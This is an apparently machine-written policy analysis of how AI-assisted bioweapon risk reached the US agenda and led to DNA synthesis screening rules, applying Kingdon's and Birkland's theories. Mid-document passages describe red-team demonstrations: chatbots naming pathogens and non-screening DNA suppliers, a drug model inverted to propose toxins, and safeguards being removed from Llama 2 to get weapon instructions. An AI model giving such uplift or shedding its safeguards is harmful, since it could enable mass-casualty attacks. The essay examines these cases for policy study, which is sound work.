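# Agenda-setting theory and the rise of AI bioweapon concern

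## What happened, and what agenda-setting theory asks

Agenda-setting theory is the branch of political science that studies why governments pay attention to some problems and not others. In 2023, governments turned their attention unusually quickly to the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) systems help someone obtain, design, make or use a harmful biological agent (AI-bio risk). Until then, this risk had mostly concerned biosecurity specialists. By the end of the year, a US presidential order and an international declaration on AI safety had both addressed it.

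Oddly, the main practical measure in the US order had been proposed almost two decades earlier. This was synthesis screening, which means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before the material ships. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a June 2004 proposal by the Harvard biologist George Church that suppliers compare every order with known dangerous pathogens. In December 2006 a federal advisory board went further and recommended that federal research money depend on buying from suppliers that screen. The government instead issued voluntary guidance in 2010. The funding condition came only on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long document about AI. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directs agencies that fund life-sciences research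 to make the use of compliant suppliers "a requirement of funding".

In the same month, the US health department finished revising its own screening guidance, which was still voluntary. Of the government's two documents on screening, only the one about AI had money behind it. When the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the detailed rules, its announcement of the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) also presented them as a way to manage the risks of AI. A rule on DNA orders thus came in as part of AI policy, after a wait of almost seventeen years.

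### Two routes from AI to biological harm

Governments had two kinds of AI system in mind, and the worry about each is different.

Chatbots are general-purpose systems that learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. The fear is that one could guide an untrained person much as an experienced colleague would. The key concept is uplift, the extra ability an AI system gives a person beyond what they could do with other available resources, so a chatbot that only repeats what a search engine would have found adds little.

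Biological design tools learn from data such as DNA sequences and protein structures, and propose new sequences and structures. Researchers use them to look for drugs. With these tools, the fear is that people who already have skills might design something more harmful than what exists in nature, or something that a screening system fails to recognise. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes a warning from NIST, the US standards institute, that current screening tools might miss AI-designed sequences.

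When governments acted, it was very unclear how much either route added to the danger. About three months after Biden's order, Walsh (2024) wrote in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* that it was reasonable to assume chatbots raise the risk somewhat, since they make published information easier to find. But he had no data to estimate by how much, and his own rough judgement was that the hard parts of an attack lay in physical work rather than in planning. He considered it largely unproven that design tools could achieve results beyond those of ordinary genetic engineering. AI systems have improved a great deal since, so Walsh's paper is poor evidence about the risk in 2026, though much better evidence about what an official could have known in 2023.

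Both routes eventually require work outside the computer. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) describe DNA synthesis as the chokepoint where a digital sequence becomes physical material. That role allowed synthesis screening, an old biosecurity measure, to pass as an answer to a new AI problem. It also lets governments respond to AI-bio risk while asking very little of AI companies. The US screening policy of November 2026, for example, puts its duties on DNA suppliers and their customers.

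### Agendas, decisions and the shortage of attention

An agenda is the short list of subjects that officials and those around them are paying serious attention to at a given time. The decision agenda is the subset of those subjects on which someone is about to make a binding or formal decision.

The American record shows the difference. In October 2022 Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wrote to the White House science office about biosecurity risks from AI. In July 2023 members of both chambers introduced bills on screening. By then the subject was plainly on the agenda of some people with power, but neither bill became law. It reached the decision agenda in the White House within months, but arguably had still not reached it in Congress by November 2026, when the Congressional Research Service could point to several bills but no statute giving an agency broad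 authority over AI in biology.

Getting a subject onto the agenda and deciding what to do about it are separate events that may have separate causes. Officials can discuss a problem for a decade without deciding anything. They can also quickly choose a remedy that is only loosely connected to whatever caught their attention, because their options depend on what specialists have already worked out. An account of agenda-setting has to explain why officials considered the question at all, rather than why they approved a particular proposal.

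Space on the list is limited because people's attention is limited. The social scientist Herbert Simon observed in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so an abundance of information produces a shortage of attention. A large government can run thousands of routine programmes at once, but a president or a committee chair can take up only a few big subjects at a time. A subject that moves up the list therefore tends to push another one down, whether or not anyone intends it.

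This is one reason why the size of a problem does not determine its rank on the policy agenda. In January 2018 a Canadian team showed that it could build horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, which strengthened the technical case for screening. OSTP began reviewing the 2010 guidance that year, and the health department held several meetings. The review then lapsed until August 2020, some months into the COVID-19 pandemic. Epstein and colleagues mention no decision against tighter screening in the interval, so the review seems to have stopped without one.

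Another difficulty is that nobody can directly observe the size of a risk like this one. Executive Order 14110 called for the funding rule and for studies of the risk at the same time, which is hard to reconcile with the view that officials measure a danger before they respond to it. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the same part of the order asked for two studies of how AI might worsen or reduce biological risks, one from the Department of Homeland Security and one from the National Academies.

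The size of the danger still matters. AI systems improved quickly in 2022 and 2023. Even without a theory from political science, it is reasonable to think that governments paid attention because the danger grew. But a growing AI danger cannot explain why the advisory board's 2006 advice to adopt a funding condition went unused for so long, because the case for that condition had nothing to do with AI.

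The rise in attention is hard to dispute, though the available count is rough. Mehta and Hopkins list 3 federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 between 2022 and early 2026. Their list counts one representative's letter the same as an executive order, so it measures activity rather than policy. It also leaves out the health department's 2020 request for public comments and its final guidance of October 2023. Adding those would change the totals slightly, but the steep rise after 2022 would remain.

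### Three theories of how attention moves

John Kingdon, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, set out the multiple streams theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He drew on case studies and 247 interviews about US health and transport policy in the late 1970s, with congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and researchers. He concluded that three processes run largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to recognise something as a problem; in the policy stream, specialists develop solutions; in the politics stream, elections, public mood and organised interests shift. Change happens when a policy window opens, a limited period in which someone can join a problem, a solution and favourable politics. Kingdon called this joining "coupling". Timing and luck matter a lot in this theory, and a solution can easily be older than the problem it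 is attached to, which makes screening look like a clear example. Mehta and Hopkins already interpret it that way. But several of the conditions they list, such as the early demonstrations of synthetic viruses and the industry's support for common standards, had been in place for years, so their list does not by itself explain the timing.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed punctuated equilibrium theory in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Kingdon had asked insiders what was on their minds, while Baumgartner and Jones counted press stories and congressional hearings over decades on subjects that included nuclear power, pesticides and smoking. They found long periods of small adjustment interrupted by punctuations, which are unusually large changes in attention or policy. In quiet times, a policy subsystem (the specialists, agencies and committees that normally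 handle an issue) keeps the issue out of public view. Sudden change happens when the issue gets a new policy image (the mix of facts and feeling through which the public understands it) and a new venue (another institution with authority to decide on it). Each encourages the other, so change tends to be fast once it begins. On this reading, the important event in 2023 was that screening stopped being a matter for biosafety officials and became part of the argument over AI.

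The theory of policy entrepreneurs has no single founder, though Kingdon did much to popularise the term. It refers to a person or group who puts time, reputation or money into advancing a proposal in the hope of a later return. Michael Mintrom tested the idea in a 1997 study of school choice, which lets parents pick among schools with public money. He surveyed people close to education policy across the American states and found that legislatures were more likely to consider school choice, and to adopt it, where an entrepreneur was active. In this theory, organised effort causes policy change. Mintrom could compare states with and without entrepreneurs, but Biden's order was a single decision by one White House, so there is no second case without the advocates' involvement to compare it with.

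The theories overlap, since Kingdon's coupling usually needs an entrepreneur to do it, but they lead to different expectations about the record. If Kingdon is right, the date should depend on a political opening, and with a different opening the same proposals would have succeeded earlier or failed. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, how people talked about the subject and who handled it should have changed before or during the burst. A strong version of the entrepreneur theory needs evidence that particular people moved the proposal into the order, which is harder to find. Much of the written record also comes from participants. Mehta and Hopkins work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, whose *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* describes required screening as "one of our main recommendations" for the Trump administration's plan. Their involvement is some reason for care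 with their account of causes, but no reason to doubt their dates.

### The record from 2022 to November 2026

Most of the screening dates below come from Mehta and Hopkins or from Epstein and colleagues.

- 26 August 2022: California enacted a law directing its state university system to buy synthetic genes from suppliers with safeguards.
- 25 October 2022: Representative Eshoo urged the White House science office to address biosecurity risks from AI.
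- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- 18 and 21 July 2023: Members of Congress introduced two proposals on gene synthesis screening.
- 21 July 2023: Seven AI companies gave the White House voluntary commitments, which included testing their systems for biosecurity risks.
- October 2023: The US health department issued its revised, still voluntary, screening guidance.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110.
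- 1–2 November 2023: The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments named biotechnology as an area of particular concern.
- 29 April 2024: OSTP published its screening framework for federally funded researchers.
- January 2025: President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.
- 5 May 2025: Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which, as Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* sets out, gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework.
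- July 2025: The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for required screening at all institutions with federal research funding.
- 16 December 2025: The European Union's proposed biotechnology act included mandatory screening.
- 29 January 2026: Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require screening across the private sector.
- June 2026: The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a statement by one of the letter's organisers.
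- July 2026: The White House issued a policy on high-risk life-sciences research that also covers certain dangerous agents first designed on a computer.
- 5 November 2026: The White House issued a national screening policy, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order, by the reckoning of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*.

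Four questions come out of this record, and a theory of agenda-setting should have something to say about each.

Why did Biden's order single out biology? One section covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it set a purchasing rule only for biology.

Why did the subject gain attention in 2023, when the advice dated from 2006 and the worst of the pandemic had passed? ChatGPT alone doesn't easily explain the timing, since Eshoo sent her letter five weeks before its release. It may still explain why so many others took up the subject afterwards.

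Why were these measures chosen? The United States put its funding condition on the purchase of DNA, though a government worried about chatbots and design tools might have started by licensing them or restricting who could use them.

Another question is how long the attention lasts. Executive Order 14110 was revoked after less than fifteen months. Within four months of the revocation, a president of the other party put screening back in a new order, but the replacement rules came more than a year late.

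## How AI-assisted biological attack became a recognised problem

Governments took up the risk of AI-assisted biological attack in 2023, when there was no known case of anyone making or using a biological weapon with an AI system's help. The warnings were about what someone might do later, so an account of the rise in concern has to begin with how people came to see a possible attack as a problem.

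### Conditions and problems

Kingdon distinguished problems from conditions, which are states of affairs that people live with, such as bad weather or an incurable illness. A condition becomes a problem once people believe that someone ought to do something about it. That belief doesn't follow from the facts alone. People may decide that a condition offends their values, that others are handling it better, or that it belongs in a different category. Kingdon's example of the last was public transport that people in wheelchairs could not use. Officials who treated this as a transport question could offer a door-to-door service, but treating it as a civil rights question meant rebuilding buses and subway stations at far greater cost. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a recent restatement of the theory, adds that the public must also see the problem as one that policymakers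 can solve.

For some time, AI-bio risk was what Kingdon calls a condition rather than a problem. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it, warned in its *Final Report* (2021) that AI might help someone engineer a more lethal pathogen. Nothing like the activity of 2023 followed. Walsh later attributed the growing attention to the governance of AI and biotechnology to a "perception" that the two fields were converging in a way that could increase harm. The word fits Kingdon's distinction well, because nobody had measured a rise in the danger but more people had come to believe in one.

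Kingdon described three ways officials come to recognise a problem. Indicators are figures that governments and researchers collect routinely, such as unemployment rates or disease counts, and a change in them suggests something is getting worse. Feedback is what officials learn about existing programmes from evaluations, complaints and visible failures. Focusing events give a problem what Kingdon called "a little push" when the figures are not enough.

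Indicators and feedback did little to draw attention to AI-bio risk. Biological attacks by groups and individuals are rare. Walsh mentions a religious group's contamination of salad bars in 1984, the attempted anthrax attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1993 and the anthrax letters of 2001. None involved AI, and a handful of incidents over several decades is too few to show a trend. There was little feedback because the guidance on DNA orders was voluntary, so a supplier that ignored it committed no violation for officials to review. If Kingdon's list is complete, it was mostly focusing events that brought the problem to officials' attention.

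### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019), a conference draft by the political scientist who has done most to define the idea, lists what Kingdon included: a crisis or disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, and a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland wants to keep only disasters, because they happen at an identifiable time and place, which lets researchers study their effects.

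Birkland's own definition dates from *After Disaster* (1997). The table compares its five parts with the two events that people most often credit with the rise of concern about AI-bio risk. The COVID-19 column follows *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-authored.

| Birkland's criterion | COVID-19 | Release of ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | No, officials had weeks of warning | Yes for the public, though OpenAI chose the date |
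| Relatively rare | Yes | Launches are common, but a reaction on this scale is rare |
| Harmful, or reveals possible future harm | Yes | No biological harm, and possible harm only by inference |
| Harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community of interest | No, the harm was global | Not where biology is concerned |
| Policymakers and the public learn of it almost simultaneously | No, officials knew first | Yes |

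Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract. He suggests looking at the following two years to find out. But if analysts call ChatGPT a focusing event because attention followed it, they can't then use the label to explain the attention. The criteria for a potential focusing event are useful mainly because analysts can apply them without knowing how much attention followed.

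### COVID-19, a crisis that lasted too long for the theory

DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 fails most of the test, although it was the largest public-health emergency in a century. Their reason is that the pandemic, unlike an earthquake, came with warning. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, the first US case came on 20 January 2020, and the first known spread within American communities was in late February.

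The finding that officials knew before the public is less secure, because the *New York Times* first covered the outbreak on 6 January, one day before the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention activated its emergency structure. The finding depends more on heavy coverage having begun only in February and March, and on reports that President Trump understood the danger earlier than he admitted.

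The pandemic took over the agenda anyway. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of emerging diseases in the *Congressional Record*, the transcript of debate in Congress, and in the *New York Times* over 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020, and estimated how much mentions rose with case numbers. An increase of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, was associated with almost 70 per cent more entries in the *Congressional Record* and over 300 per cent more newspaper stories. The correct figures are probably larger, because DeLeo and colleagues appear to have read their model's coefficients directly as percentages. The usual conversion would make the congressional increase roughly a doubling. The data cover only nine months of the pandemic, and because they count mentions of diseases by name, they don't measure attention to deliberate attacks.

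DeLeo and colleagues drop the sharp distinction between indicators and focusing events. They sort crises by how fast the signs of harm accumulate and by how long the crisis lasts. SARS in 2003 was fast and short, like a typical disaster. Avian influenza was slow and long, which gave officials time to prepare. COVID-19 was fast and long. In such a crisis, cases mount so quickly that people stop following the figures, apart from milestones such as the hundred-thousandth death, and treat the whole crisis as a single event. DeLeo and colleagues argue that a long crisis can open several policy windows, but that governments use them for relief. Congress passed eleven COVID-19 laws by the third quarter of 2020, including a package worth about $2 trillion, and DeLeo and colleagues found nothing in them designed to prevent another pandemic.

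They expected that to change once the emergency eased, and some of it did. In December 2022 Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which set up a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness. But Congress enacted neither the preparedness plan of about $65 billion that the Biden administration proposed in September 2021 nor the $88 billion over five years that it requested in its 2023 budget. In September 2023, a month before Biden's AI order, Congress let parts of the country's main preparedness law lapse. This record suggests that COVID-19 did not make biological danger in general a lasting priority for Congress.

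COVID-19 gave everyone in government the same picture of what a pandemic does. By 2023, specialists could refer to it instead of describing hospitals running out of room and economies closing down, as they had to in 2018. *How AI Can Help Prevent Biosecurity Disasters* (2023), a comment to the White House science office from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, does this in its first paragraph, where it defines the catastrophes at issue as ones that would significantly surpass COVID-19. The comparison conveys scale without any estimate of probability.

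The dispute over the virus's origin also kept laboratories in the news. In February 2023 newspapers reported that the US Department of Energy had concluded, with low confidence, that a laboratory accident was the likely source, while other agencies favoured natural spread. Within weeks, both chambers of Congress voted without dissent to declassify intelligence on the question. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the same month as that vote. It is harder to show that the dispute drew anyone towards AI-bio risk in particular. The dispute concerned a suspected accident rather than an attack, and the most natural remedy for such an accident is tighter control of risky research, which gives AI companies no role.

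Attention to biodefence rose during the pandemic. The lapsed review of the DNA screening guidance resumed, and the White House published a new national biodefence strategy in October 2022. As a result, officials were already working on biological threats when the argument about AI arose, and they could take it up. That may be the pandemic's most concrete contribution to concern about AI, though it doesn't explain why the argument reached those officials when it did.

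### Whether a product launch can qualify

ChatGPT meets the criteria of suddenness and simultaneous discovery, which COVID-19 fails, since policymakers and the public could try the same free website on the same day. Unlike COVID-19, it does badly on harm, the part of the definition that matters most for a danger.

Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a launch can be a focusing event. They regard ChatGPT's launch as a media event in the sociological sense, an occasion that an institution stages to gather public attention. Earlier AI systems had reached specialists through technical papers or limited access, but OpenAI put ChatGPT on an open web page and invited everyone to try it. Text also matters in more jobs than images do, which may be why OpenAI's earlier image generator, DALL·E, drew less attention.

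There are two difficulties with treating ChatGPT's launch as a staged focusing event. First, Rauchfleisch and colleagues cite Birkland for the view that focusing events include staged occasions such as product launches, but Birkland writes in his 2019 draft that the term mainly describes unexpected events outside the control of the major actors. He excludes protest rallies because their organisers can plan them for their own advantage, and by that standard OpenAI's launch doesn't count either. Second, OpenAI seems not to have planned much of a spectacle. Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it*, reports for *MIT Technology Review* that staff thought of it as a research preview and were astonished by the response. This partly supports calling the launch a focusing event, since an event can escape the control of the company that started it, but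 it also makes careful staging less plausible.

Kingdon's looser categories fit better. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine. He thought such symbols seldom create a concern and usually reinforce one that people already have in a vaguer form. That matches the dates here, since Eshoo's letter came before ChatGPT. Kingdon's category of personal experience also has some support. The Associated Press report on the signing of Biden's order in October 2023 quoted his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, saying that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, read bad AI poetry and heard cloned voices. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain.

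None of those experiences involved biology. ChatGPT could serve as a vivid symbol of how fast AI was improving, but somebody still had to make the argument connecting a fluent chatbot to a pathogen. Events give people an incentive to make such arguments. Birkland's (1998) study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after an event draws attention to it.

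### What changed after ChatGPT, and what did not

Any claim about ChatGPT's effect needs a baseline. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) provides one for the US executive branch. Schiff took 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had listed as its key strategic documents on AI, and coded over 4,100 paragraphs for the problems, solutions and events they mentioned.

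Biology is not among Schiff's sixteen problems. The most common is the need to realise AI's benefits, and the top four make up 44 per cent of all mentions. The problems closest to AI-bio risk are misuse by hostile actors, security and military concerns, and safety. The documents may still have mentioned biological weapons, because Schiff dropped any problem that averaged no more than one mention per document, a rule that excluded misinformation and artificial general intelligence, and he could have counted an occasional sentence about pathogens as misuse. He also did all the coding himself, so it can't be checked against a second coder's. Still, the results make it very unlikely that AI-bio risk was a regular topic in federal AI strategy before 2021.

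Schiff used a looser definition of focusing events than Birkland's and found 274 mentions of them in these documents. Nearly 96 per cent concerned such things as technical advances, victories at games, adoption by industry and competition with other countries. The documents rarely mentioned scandals, protests or the public warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Prominent people had been giving frightening warnings for years without much visible effect on this part of the government. Demonstrations of what AI could do were already the standard kind of event, and officials took them as signs of opportunity or rivalry.

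Three studies cover the period after the launch. The most direct evidence on people in office comes from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), for which Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues put the same survey questions to 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in mid-2023. Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. The share of officials expecting AI to have a positive overall impact by 2100 fell from 37 to 22 per cent, while the share expecting a negative one rose from 35 to 55 per cent.

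Those are big changes for one year. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other causes, and there are many candidates, because the same period included the release of GPT-4, rival chatbots from Microsoft and Google, and the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Local officials also had no say over the federal measures in question, and most thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years. The main findings cover surveillance, misinformation, polarisation, data security, jobs, health and great-power war, but not biological weapons. The survey therefore supports the claim that ChatGPT and the events around it made politicians readier to regulate AI, but it gives no reason to think they were thinking about biological weapons.

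Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, looked at opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. They found 318 that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were really about it. Human readers judged whether risk was part of each article's central argument. Of the 74 articles, 31 had arguments that centred on a concrete, near-term risk, 11 had arguments that centred on a hypothetical or existential one, and 32 had no such argument. The number of articles climbed steeply from January 2023, mostly because of articles about near-term risks.

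Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles and politicians wrote 14. No politician made a long-term risk the core of an article, and nine of the politicians' articles had no argument about risk at all. Long-term warnings came from very few people, and one mathematician wrote four of the eleven. The readers who labelled the articles divided them among themselves, so a different division could have changed some of the labels, and with so few articles even a few changes would noticeably affect the counts. Bruinsma and colleagues grouped their subject labels under twelve headings, including ethics, regulation and the labour market, but again none for biology. The Swedish case at least shows that public argument about AI can surge without a surge in argument about biological attack.

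Rauchfleisch and colleagues analysed a much larger set of 3.8 million Twitter posts about ChatGPT, written by 1.6 million users in 117 countries between its launch and 1 February 2023. They estimated each user's occupation and country, and each post's attitude to the product. People in programming and mathematical jobs tended to join the discussion early and be favourable, while people who write for a living tended to join later and be more sceptical. The discussion grew more critical over the two months because new people joined in, while early enthusiasts mostly kept their opinions.

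This helps correct the idea that society woke up to the dangers of AI. Something similar may have happened in government, though that is only a guess. If it did, the growing concern of 2023 would have come more from new participants, including biosecurity specialists, than from people changing their minds. But all the posts date from after the launch, so the study can't measure how much attention the launch created. The period studied also ends six weeks before GPT-4 came out.

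The three studies and Schiff's baseline suggest that ChatGPT widened the audience for any argument about AI and made politicians more willing to regulate it, but did not draw their attention to biology. The proposals in Congress fit this broad pattern. Hatz and colleagues cite a count of 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023. Biological attack had to compete for attention with other AI concerns, such as job losses and misinformation, that voters could more easily picture.

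### Demonstrations in place of an attack

Specialists and companies used demonstrations to make the connection to biology. Four came up repeatedly in the debate of 2022 and 2023, and the evidence behind them varied considerably.

The earliest warning was about chemical weapons. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) described an experiment that a small American drug company ran while preparing a talk for a Swiss government conference on weapons threats. The company's software normally steered away from toxic molecules. The researchers had it seek them out instead, and in under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that scored as highly toxic, including known chemical weapons and others that appeared to be new. They called the result a wake-up call for their colleagues.

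The number was widely repeated. It was the output of one program on one evening and tracked no trend, though it resembled an indicator. The researchers made none of the molecules and did not examine how hard they would be to make, although synthesis is a large part of the difficulty of producing a chemical weapon. The result also did not bear directly on pathogens, because toxicity scores don't measure a pathogen's ability to survive, infect and spread. It still entered the discussion of biology, partly because security policy tends to group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The result was the only one of the four demonstrations already public when Eshoo wrote to the White House in October 2022, seven months after it appeared. It may have influenced her letter, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

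When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a document on the model's risks and the company's tests for them. Outside experts had compared an early version with ordinary search engines on questions related to weapons. They reported that the model could shorten research, in some cases by several hours, and could put scattered public information into a form that a non-expert would understand. OpenAI also wrote that access to GPT-4 alone would not be enough to build such a weapon. The model's answers were often too vague to use or contained errors that would hold an attacker back.

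That finding was rather balanced, and what people took from it depended on which half they repeated. It did compare the model with something else, which made it better evidence, but OpenAI was assessing its own product and gave no data to show the size of the effect. OpenAI probably influenced officials more by doing such testing than by what it found. That July, OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House that their testing would cover ways new systems might lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI had already published an example of roughly that kind of test.

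The exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was the most vivid. For *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) asked students without scientific training to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots suggested four candidate pathogens, outlined how someone might obtain them, named DNA suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders, and noted that a person without laboratory skills could hire a contractor. The paper recommended independent testing of models before release and screening of all synthetic DNA.

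In Kingdon's terms, part of this was feedback on an existing policy. The news that some suppliers don't screen was about the voluntary guidance, and it would have been news even if no chatbot had been involved. The exercise may have been so convenient for advocates of screening because it linked a new fear to a gap they had complained about for years.

The paper appeared online in early June 2023. On 8 July, the Institute for Progress described the exercise in its response to a White House science office request for advice on national AI strategy. The institute used the result to argue that chatbots lower the barriers for small and easily hidden teams, and it recommended testing before release, ideally by a team that the government leads or supports. Members of Congress introduced their two proposals on gene synthesis later that month. The institute's comment shows that advocates presented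 the exercise to officials, but not that it persuaded them.

The main objection to the exercise is that it had no comparison group. Students with a search engine and the same hour might have found the same things, in which case the uplift would be small or nil. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued more generally that studies of AI misuse have to measure the additional risk over what people can already do with the internet, and that existing studies of AI and biological weapons had not done so adequately. Walsh notes that the early trials that did include a comparison group, by the research organisation RAND and by OpenAI, found no statistically significant difference. Identifying a pathogen is also only an early step towards having it, and nobody in the exercise tried any laboratory work.

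The students were arguably only an illustration, and the paper's title is a question. That is a fair defence of the paper but a weaker one of how others used it, because the retelling for the White House described chatbots as "enabling" the students to find the pathogens, a claim that a comparison group would have tested.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023. Anthropic had spent six months studying AI's potential contribution to biological attacks with biosecurity experts. Amodei said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and that current AI tools could fill in some of these steps, though incompletely and unreliably. He said a straightforward extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that AI systems would supply all the missing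 pieces within two to three years. He called for secure supply chains, a testing and auditing regime, and public funding to improve how AI systems are measured.

Amodei's claims went further than the other demonstrations. He answered the objection about search engines by claiming that the knowledge wasn't available there. He also gave a date, which turned a vague worry into something a senator might have to deal with before the next election. A forecast like this acts partly like a focusing event, because it makes delay look risky. But it has less force than a disaster, because nobody can dispute that a disaster happened.

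Anthropic had also briefed officials privately, and Amodei told the senators that every official briefed had found the results disquieting. The White House announced the companies' commitments, including a clause on biological weapons, four days before he testified, so the private briefings may have led to them but the public hearing could not have. If so, the important audience for this evidence was a small group of officials who saw more of it than the public did.

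Critics found the testimony harder to challenge than the MIT exercise because Anthropic kept the details confidential, on the ground that publishing them could help an attacker. This is a sensible precaution if the finding is right, but it prevents outsiders from checking the finding. Some critics questioned motives. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of lobbying for rules that would entrench their own companies. Meta gave its models away and stood to lose from such rules, so the charge of self-interest applies to both sides and doesn't help much in deciding who was right.

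According to the *Washington Post*, the technology critic Tristan Harris told senators at a closed forum on 13 September 2023 that his group had removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 model and obtained instructions for a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that the same information was on the internet. The exchange repeated the dispute over the MIT exercise and added no new data.

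None of the four demonstrations would pass Birkland's test, because interested parties planned them, they harmed nobody, and specialists usually knew of them before the public did. They fit better into DeLeo and colleagues' revised scheme, in which signs of trouble can have the same effect as an event if they accumulate fast enough. GPT-4's system card, the MIT exercise and Amodei's testimony all appeared within about four and a half months. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research finding that single events rarely open a policy window but an accumulation of them does. However, their signs of trouble were cases of disease, which are harm that has already occurred, while the demonstrations were evidence of a capability that would lead to harm only if several further things were true. More such evidence would not necessarily persuade someone who doubted those further things.

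By the autumn, senior officials had begun to accept that the risk was serious. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, warned in a speech on 26 October 2023 that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. Biden's order followed four days later, and its definition of the most powerful AI models includes those that could pose a serious risk by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to such weapons. The order brought into federal policy the concern about non-experts that had been central to the GPT-4 tests and the MIT classroom exercise.

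## DNA synthesis screening and other solutions that were ready in 2023

Biden's order responded to a fear about chatbots, but the rule it tied to funding concerned DNA purchases. Kingdon's account of the policy stream offers an explanation for the mismatch. Specialists develop proposals for years, for their own reasons, without waiting for officials to notice a problem. When a problem finally gets attention, officials mostly choose from these existing proposals.

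### How ideas survive among specialists

Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed in 1972 to describe decisions in loosely run organisations such as universities. In Brookings' summary, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision often exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways. In extracts from his book on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page, Kingdon remarks that people produce solutions partly out of self-interest, for example to keep a job or expand an office. They may therefore have a solution long before anyone raises a problem it could address.

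Kingdon described a community of researchers, congressional staff, budget officials, academics and interest-group analysts who try out ideas over lunch, in papers and at hearings. He compared their ideas to molecules in the "primeval soup" before life began, which collide and combine, and many of which fade away. New proposals are more often recombinations of old ideas than wholly new ones.

Kingdon thought the surviving ideas had four things in common. Specialists believe they would work in practice, and they fit the specialists' values, including their view of how much government should do. The budget can cover their cost. The last is political acceptability, since specialists tend to drop an idea if they expect the public or elected politicians to reject it.

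This preparation takes years, partly because people need time to get used to an idea. Kingdon called it "softening up". Advocates give speeches, publish papers and introduce bills that may have no chance of passing, then revise their proposals in response to the reaction and try again. An advocate who starts drafting only when a window opens will probably be too late. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) contrast the slow work of softening up with how quickly a subject can reach the agenda, and they note that most windows for major change close before anyone can use them.

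These criteria are easy to apply circularly, by calling a proposal feasible and acceptable because a government adopted it. Screening allows a fairer test because in 2010, thirteen years before the order, federal officials wrote down which versions of screening they considered practical and why they had rejected the others.

### From a synthetic virus to a funding proposal

In 2002 Eckard Wimmer and two colleagues at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported making live poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and commercially available DNA. Epstein and colleagues point out that the result was not very surprising, because researchers had shown in 1981 that a DNA copy of the virus's genome was infectious in cells. The 2002 work was new in that it did not require a sample of the virus. Wimmer told the *New York Times* that he meant the work as a warning about terrorists.

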